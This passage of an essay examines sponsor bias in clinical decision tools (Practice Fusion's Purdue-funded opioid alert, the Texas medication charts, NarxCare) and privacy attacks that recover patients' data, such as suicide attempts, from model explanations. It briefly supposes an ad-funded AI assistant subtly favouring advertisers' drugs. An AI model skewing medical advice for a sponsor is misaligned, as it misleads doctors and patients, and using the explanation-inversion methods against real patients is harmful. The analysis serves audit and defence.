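Most of these choices could also have an innocent explanation. For example, eight weeks is a normal length for a depression study, and every list has to have a first item. So it is hard to prove a commercial motive from the software alone.

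### A bias that an attribution doesn't show

The company could also change just one number, for example by secretly subtracting 0.80 from every patient's log-odds of stopping drug A. The woman in the earlier example, who has attempted suicide once and drinks 28 units a week, would then get a different recommendation.

| | Drug A, honest | Drug A, altered | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.00 | −1.80 | −0.80 |
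| PHQ-9 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Previous attempt | +0.72 | +0.72 | +0.18 |
| Alcohol | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Total log-odds | 0.52 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| Chance of stopping | 63% | 43% | 45% |

Before it was altered, the software recommended B by a wide margin. It now recommends A by a narrow one, although her actual chance of stopping A is still 63%.

On the log-odds scale, SHAP would give the same three contributions for drug A in both versions, because the company has changed neither the weights nor the averages. An attentive doctor might wonder why the software recommends A when the drinking and the suicide attempt both count more heavily against it. A's much better baseline would explain the recommendation, and would justify it if the baseline were accurate.

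Publishing the baseline would let critics check it. The altered software implies that 14% of average patients stop taking drug A, while the true figure is 27%. Publishing the whole formula would also show how much the recommendations have changed. The software now recommends drug B to a patient who has never attempted suicide only if she drinks more than 61 units of alcohol a week, up from 21. It used to recommend B to patients who had attempted suicide regardless of how much they drank, and now does so only above 31 units.

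An auditor could detect the bias without seeing the formula by comparing predictions with outcomes. If 200 patients with average values took drug A, the altered software would predict that about 28 would stop taking it, but about 54 actually would. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

A more cautious company could subtract 0.10 instead. This would lower A's average rate only from 27% to 25% and switch only patients who have not attempted suicide and drink between 21 and 26 units. An auditor would need roughly 4,000 average patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. A small bias in a popular product could therefore earn a lot of money and go undetected in all but the largest audits.

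### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave American doctors a free electronic record system and earned money from drug companies, some of which paid for alerts that appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open. In the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admitted taking a kickback from an opioid maker for one of these alerts. Reuters identified the maker, "Pharma Co. X" in the court papers, as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020).

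Purdue wanted to sell more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. The US Department of Justice (2020) says in its charge that Purdue paid $959,700 for the alert, split equally among the marketing budgets of its three extended-release brands. Practice Fusion had estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person. The two companies had earlier discussed software that would screen patients for a history of substance abuse but dropped the idea.

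The alert went live in July 2016. It first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer pain questionnaire. Finally, it prompted the doctor for a treatment plan and showed a menu of options.

The menu presented all the treatment options as equals, in alphabetical order, with biofeedback near the top and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" further down. It offered extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid. In a guideline published less than four months earlier, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they did start an opioid, to use an immediate-release one. Staff at both companies had read the guideline. Purdue's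 marketing staff, who had no expertise in prescribing these drugs, had helped to choose the questionnaire and the menu.

The companies publicly presented a poster about the alert that did not mention the marketing money. The poster reported that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, but it did not count prescriptions. Practice Fusion privately told Purdue that doctors were shifting towards extended-release opioids, and that pain had fallen in only 39% of the patients who took them, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Doctors tend to give strong opioids to people in worse pain, so the comparison was unfair, but it was a good reason to investigate. The companies left the alert running until spring 2019, by which time it had appeared more than 230 million times.

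Practice Fusion analysed pain scores, diagnoses and prescriptions from patients' records in its system and gave Purdue the totals as market research. A doctor at Purdue had listed worries about the project in April 2016, including "No mention of consent".

Prictor (2022), in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, writes that a government investigation uncovered the scheme, but that it is unclear how the scheme first came to light. A Purdue lawyer had expressed doubts in December 2016 and considered pausing the alert, but the documents Practice Fusion then gave for legal review did not mention the alert's commercial purpose. In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, it also had to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent body's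 approval for any future sponsored alert. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, but the claims about those are only allegations.

It is still unclear how many prescriptions the alert caused. Prosecutors put the number in the tens of thousands, because doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. Practice Fusion admitted this difference, but the facts it admitted include no figure for extra prescriptions. Doctors who received the alert may also have already had more patients in pain.

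A free AI assistant funded by drug advertising would have the same incentive as Practice Fusion, and its bias could be harder to find. Investigators could compare Practice Fusion's fixed menu with a guideline, but a language model writes a new answer each time. A bias towards an advertiser's drug might show up only in slightly more favourable wording or in the choice of which trial to cite. Because Practice Fusion's alerts followed fixed rules, the case is a reason for concern about the business model but not evidence that advertisers have influenced such an assistant. Researchers could test an assistant by giving it the same few hundred invented patient cases before and during an advertising campaign and counting how often it recommends the advertised drug. Doctors could learn who is paying from labels on the advertisements, but they would still need such tests to find out whether the money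 affects the answers.

### The Texas Medication Algorithm Project

Drug companies were trying to influence treatment algorithms long before AI. In the mid-1990s, the Texas Medication Algorithm Project began developing flow charts showing which drugs doctors in the state's public mental health system should try first for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression. A simple rule-based clinical decision-support system does much the same thing on a screen.

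The most detailed account is Rothman's *Expert Witness Report* (2010). The Texas Attorney General hired him as an expert for a lawsuit against Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Janssen made the antipsychotic risperidone (sold as Risperdal). He was working for one side, but he quotes many of the company's letters and plans.

Rothman traces the schizophrenia chart to an earlier set of guidelines, which three psychiatrists at Duke, Cornell and Columbia wrote with Johnson & Johnson's money. He counts at least $942,659 in funding. Of this, $450,000 was a grant to the three universities, $65,000 was a bonus for finishing on time, and the rest paid for conferences and distribution. One of the psychiatrists sent the company a draft and asked for comments and suggestions. A member of the Texas project later testified that the project had adopted these guidelines "wholesale". The project also took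 $75,000 directly from Johnson & Johnson and money from several of the company's competitors.

The first version of the Texas chart, from 1996, let doctors start with either risperidone or an older antipsychotic. The 1998 version put the newer drugs in Stage 1 and moved the older ones down to Stage 4. This helped every company with a patented antipsychotic, so a check for favouritism towards a single brand would have found little.

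The journal that published the guidelines named Johnson & Johnson as the funder, and its editor warned readers that few experts are immune to financial influence. But the journal called the money an "unrestricted educational grant", which normally means that the funder has no say in the content. Inside the company, staff discussed presenting the guidelines at "arms length" so that customers would not think Janssen had influenced them. Payments to officials were probably harder for prescribers to see than this funding. Houston Press reports Rothman's finding that Steven Shon, medical director of the state's mental health department, accepted at least $47,000 from sources that included Janssen.

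These payments became public because of Allen Jones, an investigator in Pennsylvania, which was adopting a version of the Texas charts. He told his story to Lenzer for *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* (2005). Jones had found an unregistered account that drug companies paid into and state employees drew on. He says that his superiors told him to back off, and he lost his job after talking to the press. In 2004 he sued in Texas, and the state later joined him. *State settles largest ever Medicaid fraud suit* (The Texas Tribune, 2012) reported that Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $158 million in January 2012. According to Claims Journal (2012), the company admitted no fault and Jones's share was 17%, or about $27 million.

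The company settled, so no court decided whether the chart was bad medicine. According to the lawsuit, older generic drugs worked just as well for "pennies per pill". A spokesperson for the Texas health agency replied that the charts were "firmly grounded in the latest research and science", according to Psychiatric News' *Company Accused of Improprieties in Marketing Risperdal*. Psychiatrists could have preferred the newer drugs for medical reasons, such as their tendency to cause fewer movement problems. Rothman's documents are strong evidence that the company tried to shape the chart, but much weaker evidence that an independent panel would have written a different one.

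### Genetic test panels for antidepressants

Several companies sell genetic tests meant to help doctors choose an antidepressant. A laboratory reads a panel of genes, and an algorithm turns the results into advice about each drug. Mangalagiu, Petrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric pharmacogenomics*, found good evidence for two of the genes, CYP2D6 and CYP2C19, which affect how fast the body breaks down certain drugs. Variants of these genes reliably predict drug levels in the blood and side effects. The evidence is weak and inconsistent for most of the genes that might predict how the brain responds to a drug. If a company combines both kinds of gene in a secret formula, the doctor can't tell which kind produced the advice.

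Clinical trials of genetic tests used to choose drugs have found small benefits at best. In a trial with 1,167 patients, those whose doctors saw the test results did not improve significantly more than the others on the main measure, average symptoms after eight weeks. However, more of them responded to treatment and reached remission. A company could truthfully advertise the remission figures and leave out the main result. In a trial with 1,944 patients in the US veterans' health system, testing led doctors to avoid drugs that conflicted with a patient's genes, but the difference in remission at 24 weeks was small and borderline.

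Psychiatric Times quotes a harsher judgement by Gregory Simon, who wrote the editorial on the PETRUSHKA trial. He said pharmacogenomic research had failed to find reproducible predictors of how patients respond to specific drugs. The two views are compatible, because a test can help a patient avoid a drug she breaks down too slowly without predicting which of the remaining drugs will relieve her depression.

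The companies have an obvious commercial interest because they earn money by selling tests, but they keep the algorithm private. Mangalagiu and colleagues report worries about opaque algorithms and sponsorship bias, and say that the size of the benefit in trials is sensitive to industry sponsorship. Critics could raise these problems by comparing published studies, without a leak. This is a weaker case than Practice Fusion because there is no evidence that anyone adjusted a recommendation to sell more tests or drugs.

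### NarxCare

NarxCare is an American tool that scores a patient's risk of misusing or overdosing on prescription drugs. It draws on state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, which include many sedatives and stimulants that psychiatrists prescribe. Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, report that 52 of the 54 American prescription monitoring programmes use NarxCare. Bamboo Health, which sells the tool, does not publish how much each factor contributes to the score. Critics say the factors may include criminal and financial records.

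Kabella and colleagues searched an archive of internal documents that opioid companies had to release in lawsuits. They found that Purdue gave Virginia $3.1 million to connect NarxCare to doctors' record systems, a grant the governor announced in 2017. That year, a coalition that included opioid makers met the FDA to argue for mandatory risk checks. NarxCare's vendor had also sponsored a 2016 study by its paid consultants, which found that the NarxCare score predicted overdose deaths. The study looked only at accidental overdose deaths in Ohio, and Kabella and colleagues say that rigorous independent tests are still missing.

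Kabella and colleagues offer a possible reason why Purdue, an opioid maker, would pay for software that leads doctors to refuse opioids. They suggest that the tool supports a story in which the opioid crisis was the fault of patients who misused the drugs, and the drugs were safe for everyone else. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation. The documents show that Purdue helped the tool to spread, but not that it influenced the formula.

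Complaints about the score became widely known in 2021, when *WIRED* described women with painful conditions such as endometriosis who said that doctors had refused them medication because of it. McCradden and colleagues imagined a woman in much the same position, whose doctor believes a score she can't contest. In 2022 the president of the California Society of Addiction Medicine and 21 colleagues wrote to the state about the secret algorithm and the lack of FDA review. In April 2023 an advocacy group, the Center for US Policy, petitioned the FDA to treat NarxCare as a misbranded medical device and recall it. Anecdotes like those in *WIRED* can't show how often the score is wrong or how many overdoses it has helped to prevent, so neither side can settle the argument without independent tests.

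### Sponsorship and trade secrets

A trial funded by a product's maker can still produce a correct result, and the maker is often the only one willing to fund a large trial. Aifred Health, for example, helped fund the AID-ME trial of its own software. A sponsor's interest can also coincide with the patient's. If a vaccine maker paid for an alert reminding doctors about a recommended vaccine, the alert might both increase sales and prevent some illness.

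This is a good reply to anyone who would reject all sponsored research, but it doesn't help Practice Fusion. What the sponsor controlled matters a lot. A company that pays for a trial and leaves the analysis to others has far fewer ways to bias the result than one whose marketing staff edit the software. Rothman also cites research linking industry money to studies' conclusions and guidelines' recommendations. Sponsorship is therefore some evidence of bias, though much weaker evidence than a failed audit.

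Companies also have a reasonable argument for keeping their models' weights secret. Collecting data and training a model is expensive, but a competitor could copy published weights for almost nothing and sell the same product. If every vendor had to publish its weights, fewer companies would invest in the research. Publishing the weights of an overdose score could also show people who want drugs to sell which behaviour to avoid.

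Protecting trade secrets doesn't justify hiding who paid, which drugs the software can recommend, what outcome it predicts or how well it did in tests, because a competitor can't build the product from those facts. A vendor could also show the software's weights in confidence to a regulator or an independent auditor. Inventors can instead seek a patent, which protects an invention in exchange for publishing how it works. James Huizenga, the doctor who developed NarxCare, patented the original method. But a patent on the method need not reveal the weights in use today, so it doesn't settle what the vendor should disclose now.

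### How common this is

Nobody can tell from these cases what share of treatment tools favour a sponsor. We know about them because an investigator risked his job, prosecutors obtained emails or courts forced companies to release their files. Kabella and colleagues point out that companies outside the opioid lawsuits never had to release theirs. The record would omit any vendor that hid its influence well, along with the many that may have done nothing wrong.

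Prictor concludes from the thirteen other alleged arrangements that there is no reason to think the Purdue deal was an isolated incident. That is fair for Practice Fusion, but all of those arrangements involved that one vendor, whose business depended on drug company money. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would have to choose products at random and examine their contracts, formulas and results.

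### Which kind of transparency would have caught it

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each kind of openness would have exposed the problem.

| | Naming the funder | Publishing the formula | Auditing outcomes | Explaining one patient's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden −0.80 | Raises suspicion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Practice Fusion | Yes, if it includes the marketers' role | Only alongside the guideline | Yes, if it counts prescriptions | No |
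| Texas project | Partly done, with little effect | Already public | Only by comparing old and new drugs | No |
| Genetic panels | Helps in judging the trials | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| NarxCare | Partly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

Naming the funder would have been most effective in the Practice Fusion case. Few doctors would have trusted a pain alert labelled "paid for by the marketing department of an opioid company, which helped to write it". A vaguer statement might have achieved very little. Readers of the schizophrenia guidelines could see that Johnson & Johnson had paid, but describing the funding as "unrestricted" suggested that the payment didn't matter.

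The Texas case also suggests that an interpretable model is not enough to show whether its recommendations are sound. The chart was about as interpretable as a treatment tool can be, since any doctor could see that it put the newer drugs first. But finding out whether they should come first required comparing them with the older drugs in patients. Similarly, Practice Fusion's menu showed all its options, but a doctor had to know the guideline to see what was wrong with it.

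An audit of Practice Fusion's alert could have revealed a problem within months by counting opioid prescriptions before and after July 2016, with a comparison group. Checking the alert's accuracy would have been pointless because it made no predictions. Practice Fusion had much of the data for such a count and shared its analysis with the sponsor.

Explaining an individual patient's result would have done the least to reveal commercial influence. Practice Fusion could have truthfully told every doctor, "This patient has reported a pain score of 4 or more twice in three months," without revealing that influence. A genetic report that names the gene behind its advice is more useful, because the doctor can look up the gene and the drug in public dosing guidelines. A patient with a high NarxCare score could use an explanation to point out a prescription that wasn't hers. Such explanations help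 with errors about one patient, but they wouldn't show that a company had skewed the advice for everyone.

Explaining an individual patient's result reveals more about her than any other form of disclosure. A hospital that suspects a vendor of favouring a sponsor should therefore ask for the contract, the baselines and the outcome data before asking for more detail about each patient.

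## Experiments on what explanations reveal about patients

Removing a patient's name and answers from an explanation doesn't necessarily make it safe to share, because the software calculated the remaining numbers from those answers. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found 57 studies, published between 2019 and 2024, on how explanations leak private information and how to prevent it. Some attacks target the patient whose recommendation the software is explaining, while others target earlier patients whose records were used to train the software. A defence that protects the earlier patients may not protect the current one.

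### Working backwards from an attribution

In the two-drug example, each input's contribution is its weight times the patient's distance from the average. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can reverse the calculation:

input = average + contribution / weight

Suppose a report on the woman in the example shows only the contributions to drug A's score: +0.20 for the PHQ-9, +0.72 for a previous attempt and +0.60 for alcohol. A reader can recover her exact values from these contributions. Her PHQ-9 score is 16 + 0.20/0.05 = 20. Her value for a previous attempt is 0.10 + 0.72/0.80 = 1, which means yes, and she drinks 8 + 0.60/0.03 = 28 units a week.

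Keeping the formula secret gives her little protection if the attacker can use the software himself. He could enter one invented patient who drinks 10 units and another who drinks 20, and see contributions of +0.06 and +0.36. The difference of 0.30 over 10 units gives a weight of 0.03, and the contribution would be zero at 8 units, which is the average. If the two invented patients also differ in the other inputs, the same two explanations give him every weight and average. He may not need these to learn whether she has attempted suicide, because that input's contribution has only two possible values, +0.72 for yes and −0.08 for no. If he assumes that a past attempt counts against the drug, he can infer one from the plus sign alone.

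Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) report in *SoK*, a systematisation of 25 attack studies, that Toma and Kikuchi showed the same for linear regression in general: exact Shapley values let an attacker reconstruct the inputs without error. Recovery is less exact in practice because commercial software usually approximates Shapley values and often explains more complicated models. In Toma and Kikuchi's tests on income, bank marketing and credit card data, the risk depended on the type of model and on how the attacker searched for the inputs.

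### Attacks on commercial explanation services

Luo and colleagues attacked an IBM software package and the explanation services of Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. They tested two kinds of attacker and assumed that both had someone's Shapley values but not the inputs behind them.

The better-equipped attacker has records of the same kind as the target's, as a rival company might. He sends 100 of them to the service and trains a small neural network to reconstruct the inputs from the explanations. He then gives the network the target's explanation to estimate the target's inputs. The average error was about 10% of each input's range, which would be roughly 3 points on the PHQ-9. This error needs to be compared with the error from guessing. On American income data, the attacker's error was 8%, compared with 19% for guesses drawn from the real distribution of the data.

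The other attacker has no real records, so he sends random ones. To estimate the target's drinking, for example, he would find the random records whose alcohol contributions were closest to hers and average the amounts of drinking in them. If those amounts varied too widely, he would give up on that input. With 100 queries he recovered at least about 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%. On hospital records of patients with diabetes, he recovered 39% of the inputs to a neural network with 100 queries and 83% with 1,600. For a random forest, he recovered 28% and 45% with the same numbers of queries.

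The inputs that mattered most to the prediction were also the easiest to recover. In one test on artificial data, the recovery error was 4% to 6% for the three inputs that determined the answer and 12% to 13% for the irrelevant ones. If a psychiatric model relies heavily on past suicide attempts, an attacker will probably recover a patient's history of attempts more accurately than details that matter less to the prediction.

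Luo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why some leakage is unavoidable. If the contributions and the noise in them both follow a normal distribution, the information that a contribution carries about its input, in bits, is

½ log₂(total variance of the contribution / variance due to noise)

The contribution carries no information about the patient only if all its variation is noise, in which case it explains nothing. If the total variance is four times the noise variance, the contribution carries one bit of information, roughly enough to answer one yes-or-no question about the patient.

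The same attack barely beat guessing when the service used LIME, which shows only that this particular attack doesn't suit LIME.

Many psychiatric displays would print "previous suicide attempt" beside the number, so no attack would be needed to recover the patient's answer. The attack matters most when a hospital deletes the patient's answers but keeps the contributions and treats them as harmless. It might send them to the vendor so that engineers can check whether the model still works properly. Luo and colleagues describe companies sending explanations to outside providers for this kind of analysis, and warn that the companies may not realise how sensitive the numbers are.

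### Facts the model never received

A developer might respond by leaving the most sensitive inputs out of the model. Duddu and Boutet tested whether this works for race and sex. Oksuz and colleagues report that the pair trained a program to infer these attributes from explanations, across four datasets and four types of model. The program did better than one given only the predictions, and explanations still leaked the attributes when neither the training data nor the inputs contained them.

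This is possible because other inputs are correlated with the missing one. Suppose the clinic deletes "previous suicide attempt" from its software but keeps the number of emergency visits and the list of current drugs. Patients who have attempted suicide may still have a typical pattern of contributions, which an attacker who has seen enough known cases could learn to recognise. Deleting the input still has some value, because the software can no longer print it.

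The results of such attacks are easy to exaggerate. If nine in ten patients have never attempted suicide, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without revealing anything about any individual. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an attack's results with what someone could guess from the base rate and obvious proxies.

### How an attacker gets the explanation

An attack that requires the vendor's internal files is much less worrying than one that needs only a printed explanation left in a printer. Oksuz and colleagues sort the 25 studies by how the attacker obtains the explanation, and find five ways. The clinical examples below are invented.

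| Route | Example in a clinic | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the software | Someone with an account enters a colleague's details and reads the explanation | Less detailed explanations, checks on who is asking |
| Working it out from predictions | A user changes one input at a time and watches the percentages move | Limits on predictions as well as explanations |
| Getting a report made for someone else | A relative finds a printout, or a thief copies the stored reports | Access controls, encryption, early deletion |
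| Inside access | An engineer sees the files used to train or debug the model | Restricted privileges, audits of staff access |
| A published model | The vendor releases a simplified copy of its model | Privacy tests before release |

Switching off the explanation feature closes only some of these routes, since a user who can see predictions may be able to build an explanation from them. Luo's attack combines two of the routes: the attacker practises on explanations of records he entered himself, then applies what he has learned to a report made for somebody else. Limiting queries would not stop him from reading a stolen report.

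Oksuz and colleagues conclude that a stored explanation is itself sensitive data. If a psychiatrist corrects a false entry about drug use at a patient's request but old explanations remain in the vendor's logs, the entry can still be recovered from them, and may be easier to find there than in a long set of notes. The hospital therefore needs to protect and delete explanations along with the records they came from.

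In 13 of the 25 studies, the goal was to copy the model rather than learn about a person. In one, an attacker requested counterfactual explanations on income data and built a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Copying mainly threatens the vendor's trade secrets, but an attacker with a good copy can also test attacks on patients' reports privately, with no query limit.

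### Whether a patient's record trained the model

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that classifies types of cancer, where confirming that someone was in the training data exposes information about their health. In psychiatry, PETRUSHKA's first model was trained on data from people taking fluoxetine, so anyone who could confirm that a colleague's record was in that data would learn that she had taken an antidepressant.

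The attacker must already know a lot about the colleague, because he has to enter her record to run the test. If that record lists her prescriptions, he learns almost nothing new by confirming that she is in the training data. He learns most when the record comes from a less revealing source, such as an occupational health form, and the training data come from a clinic for addiction or psychosis.

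*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested this with gradient explanations, which measure how steeply the prediction changes when each input changes a little. Training tends to make a neural network confident about its training records, and a confident prediction hardly changes when an input changes slightly. Contributions for training records are therefore often small and similar to each other. The attacker measures how much a record's contributions vary and guesses that the record was in the training data if the variation is below a threshold. Attackers can find a good threshold by training their own models on similar data.

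Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing whether a record did would be right 50% of the time. The attack did better than guessing on Texas hospital stays, which had 6,170 inputs per patient, but not on records of patients with diabetes, which had 127 inputs per patient.

Overfitting, where a model learns its training records too closely, explains much of the difference. The Texas model, which predicted a patient's main procedure from 100 possibilities, was right for 98% of its training patients but only 52% of new ones. The diabetes model, which predicted whether a patient would soon return to hospital, was right for 64% of its training patients and 61% of new ones, so an attacker had little difference to detect. Shokri and colleagues also found that the attack worked better when they trained a model for longer and let it overfit more.

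The number of inputs matters too. In artificial datasets with 100 inputs or fewer, contributions were almost unrelated to membership. With 1,000 to 10,000 inputs, a relationship appeared, but it weakened beyond that as the model struggled to learn even the training data. With thousands of inputs, hardly any patient closely resembles another, so a flexible model can fit each one separately.

This is fairly reassuring for software that uses a short questionnaire. The two-drug formula has only a baseline and three weights for each drug, which leaves almost no room to memorise anyone. But the risk may be greater when a model has few training patients for each input. The online therapy model by Kelly and colleagues had 91 inputs and 801 training patients, or about nine patients per input. Shokri's diabetes model had about 39, and a shopping model that the attack did succeed against had about 17.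 Kelly's model is much simpler than a neural network, which should make it harder to attack, so this comparison is only a reason to test it. Any vendor can easily start by checking whether its model predicts much better for training patients than for new ones.

### When a safe method stops looking safe

Shokri and colleagues found no useful signal in explanations from methods that test many altered copies of a record, such as SmoothGrad, and attributed this to how the methods work. LIME is also a method of this kind, but in 2026 Hamdache and colleagues published an attack that works on it.

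Their attack uses the simple linear model that LIME fits around each patient. From its weights and baseline, the attacker calculates how far the patient is from the point where the prediction would change:

distance = |predicted value − 0.5| / length of the weight vector

Training records often lie further from that point than other records, but in some datasets they lie closer. The attacker therefore first checks about 30 records that he already knows were or were not in the training data. After that, he needs only one query per person. The attack was right 64% of the time on the Texas hospital data, where guessing would again get 50%. On income data with only 14 inputs, its success was close to chance.

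The requirement for 30 known records is an obstacle, though a hospital that contributed some of the training data would have them. More generally, Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that a failed attack doesn't prove a system safe, because a stronger attack might succeed. A vendor whose privacy test is several years old should repeat it with current attacks.

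All these success rates also make the risk to patients look greater than it would be in a real population. Suppose 2,000 of a region's 100,000 patients were in the training data, and an attack classifies 82% of people correctly in both groups. It would flag 1,640 training patients and 17,640 others, so only about one in 12 of the people it flags would have been in the data. Researchers can account for this by reporting how many training patients an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few other people. Such an attack may identify a few unusual patients with near certainty even if it is useless for everyone else.

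### Counterfactuals and similar patients

A counterfactual explanation makes membership inference easier because it shows directly how far a patient is from a different recommendation. On the Texas data, Hamdache and colleagues inferred membership correctly up to 82% of the time with counterfactuals, compared with 64% with LIME. Even a missing explanation could help an attacker. One method found a valid counterfactual for 96% of the people outside the training data but only 78% of those in it, presumably because the search stopped before reaching the more distant counterfactuals.

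Other results vary a lot. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which an attack on credit data found 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Several of the study's tests on income and diabetes data gave results close to chance. In a 2026 study by Ezzeddine and colleagues, adding counterfactuals to an attack on EEG data (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%. Some researchers use brain recordings to predict who will respond to an antidepressant, so this may be the membership result most relevant to psychiatry. However, it comes from a single EEG dataset and doesn't show that counterfactuals based on a questionnaire would leak as much.

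Counterfactuals can also expose other patients through linkage, which means matching a supposedly anonymous record to a named person. Some programs build a counterfactual by starting with a real patient who got the other recommendation and copying some of that patient's values. Suppose the software tells a man that it would have recommended drug A to "a 52-year-old midwife with three children who drinks 4 units a week and has been in hospital twice for psychosis". A neighbour could recognise the midwife from her age, job and children, and learn about her drinking and psychosis. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens described this kind of attack in 2023. It requires no statistics or access to the model, so it may be the most realistic attack for a psychiatric clinic in a small town.

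Programs that explain a prediction by showing the most influential training records are even riskier. Shokri and colleagues found that when a patient's record was in the training data, such a program often showed that same record to explain her result. When the data had many inputs, they could reconstruct almost the entire training set by choosing their queries carefully. Unusual records tend to have more influence on a model, which puts minorities at higher risk. A clinic that finds group totals too vague could show invented patients instead, if it checks that they aren't close copies of real ones.

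### How much of the leak comes from the explanation

An attack that uses explanations may succeed for other reasons. To find out what the explanation itself adds, Oksuz and colleagues propose running the same attack with and without it:

added leakage = success with prediction and explanation − success with prediction alone

To measure how much explanations help an attacker, an experiment has to keep the attacker's data, method and number of queries the same. Many studies change several of these at once. Liu and colleagues tested an attack guided by explanations of images, which scored 0.92 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. But a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement. Shokri and colleagues found that if an attacker already knew how large the model's error was on a record, adding the explanation gave no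 further advantage.

An explanation can reveal much more about the patient it concerns than the recommendation alone does. Suppose that one in ten of the patients who have never attempted suicide drinks more than 21 units a week. Out of 1,000 patients in the two-drug clinic, the software would recommend drug B to the 100 who have attempted suicide and to the 90 others who drink that much. Even without the explanation, someone who sees "Drug B" can raise his estimate of the chance of a past attempt from 10% to 53% (100 in 190). If he also sees the contributions, he knows for certain whether the patient has attempted suicide.

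### Training the model privately

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system releases. Imagine two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one patient's record is missing from D′. A random procedure M, such as a way of training a model, satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

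A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, someone who thought it 50% likely that a patient was in the data can become at most 73% sure, whatever attack they use. The usual way to train a neural network with this kind of privacy is to cap each record's influence at every step and then add noise.

The guarantee also covers explanations if the software produces them using only the privately trained model and the patient's own inputs. If it also uses the original records, those records need separate protection.

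Private training does not protect the patient who receives the explanation, because her record is not in the training data. Suppose the clinic retrains the two-drug software privately, and the noise changes drug A's weight for alcohol from 0.03 to 0.031. The woman's report would show a contribution of +0.62, and an attacker who divides that by the new weight would still find that her alcohol intake is 20 units above the average.

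Dropout, a common protection against overfitting, may increase the risk to a patient's privacy. It switches off random parts of a neural network during training, which can make it harder to tell whose records were in the training data. Luo and colleagues expected dropout to weaken their attack as well, but it made the attack more accurate because the smoother model was easier to reverse.

Private training reduced membership inference in tests by Liu and colleagues, but it could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations. Cresswell warns that private training also tends to widen differences in accuracy between groups, because the cap on each record's influence most affects records that the model predicts poorly, and these often come from groups with little data. Developers should therefore report the model's accuracy for such groups before and after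 private training.

### Making the explanation private

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, add noise to the explanation itself. Like LIME, their method explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, but it fits that model to a stored set of real records and adds noise at each step. This limits what the explanation can reveal about any one of those records.

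Each new explanation reveals a little more about patients. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 50 explanations with an ε of 0.1 each, which a busy clinic could produce in a day, total 5. At that level, one record could make a given result almost 150 times as likely, which is a very weak limit. Patel and colleagues slow the privacy loss by reusing the explanation of an earlier, very similar patient, and by starting each new calculation from an old result. Once the clinic has used up its privacy allowance, the software can build further explanations only from those it has already released.

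Their method works best with many records and few inputs. Their example uses 100 million records, but PETRUSHKA's first model, which is large by psychiatric standards, used fewer than 200,000. Patel and colleagues also found that stronger privacy protection for the underlying model made the explanations worse.

None of this protects the explained patient either. Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy can't protect that patient without destroying the explanation, because it would have to make the reports for any two patients nearly the same. It would give almost identical reasons for a woman who has attempted suicide and a teetotaller who hasn't. They are right if every input needs strong protection. A clinic could randomise only one or two inputs, but if it hid the suicide attempt that way, the doctor would sometimes receive a false reason for the recommendation.

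### Noise, clipping and coarser wording

A simpler defence is to add random noise to the numbers without guaranteeing any particular level of privacy. If the clinic adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each of the woman's contributions for drug A, an attacker's estimate of her drinking will typically be off by about 10 units (0.3/0.03 = 10), which is enough to be useful.

The noise doesn't hide the suicide attempt nearly as well. The two possible contributions, +0.72 and −0.08, are 0.80 apart. An attacker who guesses "yes" whenever the noisy number is above the midpoint between them, 0.32, would identify about 91% of the patients who have attempted suicide. The attacker would also wrongly flag 9% of those who haven't, and because they are far more numerous, only about half of the flagged patients would have made an attempt. With a threshold of 0.57, the attacker would find about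 70% of the patients who have attempted suicide, and about 83% of the flagged patients would have made an attempt.

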